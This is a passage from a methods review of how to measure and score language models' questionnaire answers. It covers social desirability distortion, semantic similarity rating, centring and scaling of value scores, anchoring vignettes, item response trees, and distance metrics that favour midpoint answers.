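Okada and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people whose trait levels the researchers had set. It answered the 60 statements on a seven-point scale and also as 30 pairs. It did both twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. The researchers measured distortion as the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

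Across nine models and five traits, all 45 results showed a significant shift in the desirable direction on the ordinary scale, but only 4 did with the pairs.

The traits estimated from the pairs usually correlated less strongly with those the researchers had set than estimates from the ordinary scale did, though the correlation was mostly still 0.5 or higher. This may be partly because the pairs produced half as many answers. Okada and colleagues recommend the pairs when the setting encourages socially desirable answers, and say that ordinary ratings may be better when it doesn't.

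The questionnaire's design explains part of the fall in distortion. In each of the 30 pairs, the two statements describe either the generally desirable ends of their traits or the undesirable ends. If a respondent becomes more desirable on every trait, the comparisons change only where the two statements differ in strength. This makes the questionnaire hard to fake, but it would also be poor at detecting a respondent who really was better on every trait. Noisier scores could also lower measured distortion, because the measure divides by the spread of the changes.

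The method targets social desirability bias, which is not one of the three main explanations of neutral answers. It could still help with midpoints that a model uses to avoid an embarrassing answer, because neither statement in a pair is more embarrassing than the other. But the method keeps the midpoint, and Okada and colleagues do not report how often models answered "About the same". A model that always gave that answer would show no distortion, but its scores would also be unrelated to the traits it was supposed to play. The accuracy results therefore make this unlikely as a general pattern.

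A weaker midpoint habit could go unnoticed, because the statistical model's thresholds vary between pairs but not between respondents. The model would treat a habit of answering 4 as a sign that the two statements fit equally well. Researchers who adapt the method to values should count the 4s and give some pairs on a six-point scale, which has no midpoint.

### Turning written answers into ratings

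Models may also use the midpoint less if they don't have to choose a number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal et al., 2025) tested this with 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played the respondents, using details such as age and income.

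When the models had to reply with a number from 1 to 5, they mostly chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5. Most people chose 4 or 5. The researchers then had the models answer briefly in words and converted the text in two ways. In the first, a new instance of the same model read the text and gave it a rating, guided by examples. The second, called semantic similarity rating, works as follows:

1. Write an anchor statement for each point on the scale, from one that makes a purchase unlikely to one that makes it likely.
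2. Use an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, to measure how similar the reply is to each anchor.
3. Subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all of them.
4. Divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.40, 0.44, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.46. Subtracting the lowest, 0.40, from each leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.06, which add up to 0.32. The reply therefore counts as 0% for rating 1, 12.5% for 2, 31% for 3, 37.5% for 4 and 19% for 5. Maier and colleagues averaged the results from six sets of anchors.

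The table compares the methods. Similarity of spread is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's and people's ratings, so 1 means the distributions are identical. The product score is the correlation between the model's and people's average ratings of the products, as a percentage of the correlation that two halves of the human sample would have with each other.

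| Model and method | Average rating | Similarity of spread | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, number only | 2.96 | 0.26 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, text rated by GPT-4o | 3.67 | 0.72 | 85% |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | 3.77 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, number only | 3.17 | 0.39 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text rated by Gemini | 3.33 | 0.59 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, semantic similarity | 3.51 | 0.80 | 91% |

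Both text methods brought the models' ratings closer to people's average of 4.0, which suggests that many of the 3s came from the request for a number. The product scores improved less, because the few 2s and 4s among the direct ratings already indicated which products people preferred. Telling the models to use the top of the scale also made their ratings look somewhat more human, but lowered the correlation with people's product ratings.

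Semantic similarity rating creates some of the spread itself. In the example, one reply contributes to four different ratings, so even a thousand identical replies would produce a wide distribution. Having a model rate the text gives each reply a single number, so a spread in those numbers is better evidence that the replies varied.

A human-looking spread also doesn't show that the answers are good. When Maier and colleagues left out the personal details, the spread of Gemini's ratings became more like that of people's ratings, with similarity rising to 0.91. But the ratings became a worse guide to which products people wanted, and the product score fell from 92% to 50% with the best set of anchors.

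### Checking the conversion

A converted distribution can look right even if individual texts get the wrong ratings, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) therefore tested a version of the method on 69 short human-written answers with known ratings. This version gave the expected rating 65–67% of the time with one embedding model and 77% with another. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the expected rating 80–87% of the time when they rated the same texts directly.

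The wording of the anchors mattered most. In a pilot with 17 texts, replacing formal anchors such as "I am very dissatisfied" with vivid everyday descriptions raised accuracy from 53% to 82%. The method did worst on questions about importance, with only 3 of 9 texts rated correctly by either embedding model. The sample is small, but the result matters because value questionnaires often ask how important something is.

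Vera Pichardo also had Claude write 345 answers and found that the errors in Claude's own ratings of them varied only a quarter as much as those of semantic similarity rating. Claude's ratings were also correct more often, 73% of the time compared with 50%, and a more accurate rater makes smaller errors, so the low variation is not necessarily the artificial precision that Vera Pichardo takes it to be. Claude rated the texts 0.23 points too low on average. Semantic similarity rating had almost no average bias, but it pulled extreme answers towards the middle.

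All the texts were in English and about consumer topics. One researcher set the expected ratings, and Vera Pichardo estimates that a second reader might reasonably disagree with about 20% of them.

### Whether human-like answers are the right goal

Maier and colleagues adjusted their anchors by hand to suit the 57 surveys and judged the method by how closely its results matched people's answers. That test is sensible when a model plays a shopper, but a model answering as itself has no human sample it ought to match. If the model holds a moderate view on obedience, choosing anchors until its answers spread out like those of a country's population would create a false appearance of disagreement.

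The conversion can also bring back the ambiguity that separate neutral options remove. Maier and colleagues wrote their middle anchor to express "indifference or uncertainty". In Vera Pichardo, a test answer that begins "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need" has an expected rating of 3. Refusals are a bigger problem because the similarities always add up to 1, so a reply such as "As an AI, I have no opinion on this" would still produce a rating.

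Having a model write its answer before anyone assigns a number is useful for measuring the model's own values. Researchers could then sort the texts into those that take a side and the four kinds of neutral answer, and rate only those that take a side or express a balanced view. They should set the categories and rating anchors before they see the results, and check them against the judgments of several human readers, not against the distribution of human opinion.

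## Scoring answers so that the pull to the middle can be seen

When researchers score a model's answers, common corrections remove a habit of rating everything high or low. They cannot distinguish a strong view expressed mildly from a mild one without extra information, such as items with a known answer. Scores that measure how close a model's answers are to people's can hide the pull to the middle, because middle answers often score well.

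### Subtracting a respondent's average

Schwartz observed that some people rate most values as highly important, some use the middle of the scale and others rate only a few values highly. In his theory, behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and therefore on how important each value is compared with the others. One way to measure this is centring, which subtracts a respondent's average over all the value items from each of their scores.

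Suppose three respondents have the same views on benevolence, self-direction, tradition and power. The first reports them accurately on a five-point scale, the second adds 1 to every rating, and the third moves every rating halfway to 3.

| Respondent | Ratings | Average | After centring | After also dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4, 3.5, 2.5, 2 | 3 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
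| Adds 1 | 5, 4.5, 3.5, 3 | 4 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| Moves halfway to 3 | 3.5, 3.25, 2.75, 2.5 | 3 | 0.5, 0.25, −0.25, −0.5 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |

Centring makes the second respondent match the first, but the third respondent's priorities still seem half as strong. Schwartz accepts such differences as real because he assumes that some people distinguish more sharply between their values than others do. That assumption is riskier for a model, because its narrow range of answers may be a habit.

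Centring can also remove meaningful differences between respondents. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed the answers of 54,673 people in 29 European countries. People with a higher average rating across all values were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). Borg and Bardi suggest that the average partly measures how much a person is guided by values. But people also rated their own well-being, so a habit of giving high ratings could explain some of the correlation. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre. Researchers can avoid the choice by reporting the average next to the centred scores, which also lets readers see whether a model endorsed all the values or none of them.

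### Dividing by the spread

The last column of the table divides each centred score by the standard deviation of the respondent's own ratings. This removes the compression, so all three respondents look the same. However, a respondent whose priorities really were mild would look the same too, so the calculation also erases the difference between a moderate view and a strong one.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise, which is why Schwartz advises against it. Suppose a model answers 21 items on a five-point scale with twenty 3s and a single 4. The standard deviation of its answers is only 0.21, so the 4 becomes a score of 4.47. For a respondent who uses all five options equally often, a 5 becomes only 1.41. If the stray 4 falls on a tradition item in one run and a power item in the next, the model's priorities will seem to have reversed. If all 21 answers are 3, the standard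 deviation is 0 and the score is undefined.

### Adding a compression factor

The equation that Meyer and colleagues used to separate a trait from a directional bias has no term for a pull to the middle. A compression factor, *λ*, adds one:

*x* = *m* + *λk*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

As before, *m* is the midpoint, *θ* the trait, *b* the directional bias and *ε* the noise. The key *k* is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. If *λ* is 1, the respondent uses the full scale. If it is 0.5, every answer moves halfway to the midpoint, and if it is 0, the items' content has no effect.

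The equation also explains the table. When all items are ordinary, centring removes *b* but leaves every score multiplied by *λ*. Dividing by the spread then removes *λ*.

With enough items, the noise averages out. The average answers to ordinary items (*F*) and reverse-keyed items (*R*) are then:

*F* = *m* + *λ*(*θ* − *m*) + *b*

*R* = *m* − *λ*(*θ* − *m*) + *b*

Adding them still reveals the bias, but subtracting them yields only a product:

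(*F* − *R*)/2 = *λ*(*θ* − *m*)

On a five-point scale, a respondent with a strong view (a trait level of 5) and a *λ* of 0.5 therefore has the same averages as one with a mild view (a trait level of 4) and a *λ* of 1, if neither has a directional bias.

A longer questionnaire does not solve this. One that measures ten traits yields ten products but has eleven unknowns, the ten trait levels and *λ*. A researcher can learn that a model's view on tradition is twice as far out as its view on power, but not how far either view is from the middle.

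Political scientists have the same problem when voters place themselves and politicians on a scale from left to right. As *Hierarchical Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* explains, respondents may shift all the positions in one direction, or stretch or shrink the distances between them. Aldrich and McKelvey solved this by having many people place the same politicians. Because a politician's real position is the same for everyone, differences between the placements show how each person uses the scale. Researchers who study models need a similar fixed point.

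### Items with a clear answer

One kind of fixed point is an item to which almost any attentive respondent would give a clear answer. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compares six open models with 1,282 Norwegians on a Norwegian version of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, and uses two such items as an attention check. Answers run from 1 to 6. A respondent passes by answering 3 or lower on the item that calls for a low answer and 4 or higher on the item that calls for a high one.

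Among the Norwegians, 92.2% passed. When the options ran from low to high, three of the models were at least as likely to pass as the Norwegians, and the other three were much less likely to. These three gave fairly flat answers, but their average scores were close to the human ones, so without the check they would have seemed to imitate Norwegians well.

This check tests only whether a respondent chooses the right side. To estimate *λ*, a researcher also needs to know how strong the answer should be. People's average answer is a better standard for this than the end of the scale. The end is too strict, since only 33% of the Norwegians chose 1 on the first item and 6 on the second. Suppose that on clear items with a five-point scale, people average 4.8 and a model averages 3.9. The model's average is 0.9 points from the midpoint of 3 and people's average is 1.8 points from it, so the model's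 *λ* is half that of people.

Dividing the model's other scores by this figure assumes that it compresses contested items to the same degree. That assumption fails if the model follows a rule against taking sides, because the rule wouldn't affect its answers to clear items. Comparing its answers to clear and contested items is still useful. If a model answers clear items firmly but contested ones with a 3, the 3s probably reflect a trained rule or a considered view rather than a general habit of choosing the middle. If it also answers clear items with a 3, its 3s on contested items are poor evidence of moderation.

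### Anchoring vignettes

Another fixed point is a short description of an invented person, called an anchoring vignette. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then rated five invented people who lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, who has the most say because she supports a candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is about to win, to Moses, who has the least because he cannot vote and "suffers in silence".

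In their raw answers, Mexican respondents reported having less say in government than Chinese respondents did, although Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office. When King and colleagues instead scored each respondent by where they placed themselves among the invented people, the Mexicans scored higher. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, one of the invented people.

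For a scale without rounding or noise, King and colleagues give a simple formula. If a respondent rates the low vignette *z*₁, the high vignette *z*₂ and themselves *y*, their corrected level is:

corrected level = (*y* − *z*₁)/(*z*₂ − *z*₁)

Here 0 is the level of the low vignette and 1 is the level of the high one. The formula can distinguish the two respondents on a value such as tradition, which a questionnaire alone could not do. The last two respondents in the table rate themselves the same.

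| Respondent | Low vignette | High vignette | Self | Corrected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly strong view, full scale | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Same view, all ratings moved halfway to 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Milder view, full scale | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.50 |

A researcher could try this with a model by describing one person who turned down a better job to keep up a village festival and another who stopped attending years ago. The model would rate how important tradition is to each of them and, in a separate conversation, to itself.

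The method assumes that respondents understand the vignettes in the same way and that they use the scale for themselves as they do for the invented people. Models may well break the second assumption. A model with a rule against sharing opinions could rate the festival-goer 5 and itself 3, and the formula would treat that 3 as a moderate view. Vignettes can therefore correct for a model's habits in using the scale, but not for its reluctance to answer about itself. They also fail if the model rates everyone 3, because the formula then divides by zero.

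### Choosing the midpoint and choosing a side as separate steps

A compression factor moves every answer toward the midpoint by the same proportion, turning a 5 into a 4, for example. A model may instead choose the midpoint on some items and answer the rest without moderating them. Solar Decide Flash seems to fit this second pattern better, since it often chose both the midpoint and the ends of the scale in the October workplace audit.

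Item response trees describe such behaviour as a series of decisions. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A new model for Acquiescence*, credit Böckenholt with a version from 2012 that covers both a preference for the midpoint and a preference for the ends. On a five-point scale, the respondent first decides whether to choose the midpoint, then which side to take, and then whether to choose the end of that side. If *q* is the probability of choosing the midpoint, *s* the probability of agreeing once the respondent takes a side, and *e* the probability of going to the end, then:

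P(3) = *q*

P(4) = (1 − *q*) × *s* × (1 − *e*)

P(5) = (1 − *q*) × *s* × *e*

The formulas for 2 and 1 replace *s* with 1 − *s*. In a full analysis, each probability depends on both the respondent and the item.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers about tradition, scored so that higher numbers mean more respect for it. It chooses 1 twice, 2 ten times, 3 sixty times, 4 twenty-four times and 5 four times. The average is 3.18, which looks almost neutral. The tree separates the midpoint rate, 60%, from the share of the other 40 answers that favor tradition, 70%. Those 40 answers may come from the items on which the model leans most clearly, so we can't infer from them which side it would have chosen on the other 60.

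According to *Response style analysis with threshold and multi-process IRT models*, item response trees can separate the trait being measured from tendencies that the response scale produces. But a high midpoint rate on one topic could still come from a habit, a rule or a moderate view, so researchers should compare the rate across topics.

Questionnaires with six options need a different tree. *Investigating heterogeneity in IRTree models for multiple response processes* (2024) describes one in which the respondent first agrees or disagrees, then decides whether to give a mild answer. If not, the respondent decides whether to choose the most extreme option. This tree would suit the Portrait Values Questionnaire, where mild answers take the place of a midpoint.

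These analyses need a lot of data. *Distinguishing between models for extreme and midpoint response styles* found that standard statistical criteria worked well for choosing between competing descriptions of the two styles if the sample was large enough, the test long enough and the styles strong enough. A hundred answers from one model to the same question are not equivalent to answers from a hundred respondents, so for a single model, simple counts by topic may be all the data can support.

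### Scores that reward the middle

Researchers often judge a model by the average distance between its answers and people's. The table shows this distance for two invented populations on a five-point scale.

| Model's answer | People spread evenly from 1 to 5 | Half of people answer 1, half answer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 or 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 or 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the first population, a model gets the best score by answering 3, although only a fifth of people give that answer. In the second, nobody answers 3, but it scores as well as any other answer. In general, the median human answer minimizes the average distance to people's answers, so a model that always picks the midpoint does well wherever opinion is spread around the middle.

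In their European Social Survey study, Wightman and colleagues included an imaginary respondent who always answers at the midpoint. This respondent has no views, so if it seems closer to one social group than another, it must be because the first group gives answers nearer the midpoint. This baseline did not explain the study's main differences between groups, though it may explain some of them.

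The baseline matters as much for the models' overall scores. The main text names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as the models that tend to answer at the midpoint, while the appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. These three had the highest scores of the ten models, with Mistral Large (0.708) and Opus 4.6 (0.703) behind Opus 4.7. This may be because they share more of people's views, but a score that favours midpoint answers would produce the same ranking.

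Wightman and colleagues also found that Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large were further from people who gave stronger answers. They point out that random answering would have the same effect. That explanation is unlikely here, because both models gave the same answer in all 20 runs on about two-thirds or more of the questions.

The Norwegian study used a more refined measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance between a model's five moral foundation scores and the human averages. This measure gives less weight to gaps in directions where people vary a lot. A respondent who ignores the questions can still score well on it. The table compares the models' results with those of two constant respondents, whose distances are calculated from the published human averages, standard deviations and correlations.

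| Respondent | Squared distance from the Norwegian average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 6.26 |
| Always scores 3.5, the centre of the scale | 3.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3 14B, answering as a Norwegian | 2.37 |
| Gemma 4, answering as a Norwegian | 2.05 |
| Always answers 4 | 2.0 |

Someone who answered 4 to every question would be as close to the Norwegian average as the better of the two models with a persona. Individual Norwegians are not especially close to that average themselves. Their mean squared distance from it is about 5, which equals the number of scores. A small distance therefore shows that a model resembles the average, but not that it answers as a person would.

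The persona may have helped partly by making the answers milder. It tells the model that it has a "moderate" moral outlook typical of Norwegians, though Andersen and Dichas describe it as neutral. Another of their experiments shows how much flattening the scores can help. They altered Gemma 4's internal activity to push it towards betrayal and away from loyalty. Instead, the gap between its highest and lowest foundation scores shrank from 12.6 points to 4.7, and its squared distance, measured with the options in one order, fell from 5.42 to 1.87.

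One remedy is to score each model against the midpoint respondent:

improvement = 1 − (model's distance / midpoint respondent's distance)

If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a model that always answers 3 scores 0, and one that always answers 5 scores −0.67. A model usually has to track differences between the items to score well above 0. But if people's answers lean to one side on most items, a model can do so by giving the same answer every time, so a better baseline is the constant answer closest to people's.

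### Averaging over option orders

Andersen and Dichas also asked every item in two versions, one with 1 as the low end of the scale and one with 1 as the high end. They converted the reversed answers back and averaged the two scores. The direction of the scale made a large difference. Gemma 4's squared distance from the Norwegian average was 5.42 in the first version and 2.80 in the second, and Qwen3 14B's was 8.98 and 4.42.

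They averaged scores across the two orders only for models that passed the attention check in both. Qwen3 8B had a 99% chance of passing in the first order but only a 30% chance in the second, so it seems to have responded to the numbers more than to their labels. Averaging its scores would have mixed meaningful answers with answers based on a misreading of the scale.

Even for the other models, Andersen and Dichas do not claim that the average is closer to the truth than either score. Averaging works if the bias is equally strong in both orders. Suppose a model's view is 4 on a six-point scale, and a preference for high numbers raises its answer to 5 in one order. If the preference lowers the answer to 3 in the other order, the average is 4, which is correct, but if it has no effect in the other order, the average is 4.5. Andersen and Dichas warn that the bias could be unequal in this way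 if the model favours the last option or a particular label.

The ends of the scale create a similar problem. If a model's view is a 6, the highest possible answer, the same preference cannot raise its answer in one order but lowers it to 5 in the other, so the average is 5.5. Averaging can therefore pull strong views towards the middle even when it corrects moderate ones.

### What to report

A study that draws conclusions from neutral answers should report:

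- the shares of midpoint answers, endpoint answers and refusals, for the model and for any human comparison group
- each respondent's average and spread before any centring or division
- the results for each response format and option order, before averaging them
- the answers to any items or vignettes that call for a clear answer
- the scores that a respondent who always chose the midpoint and one who answered at random would get under the same method.
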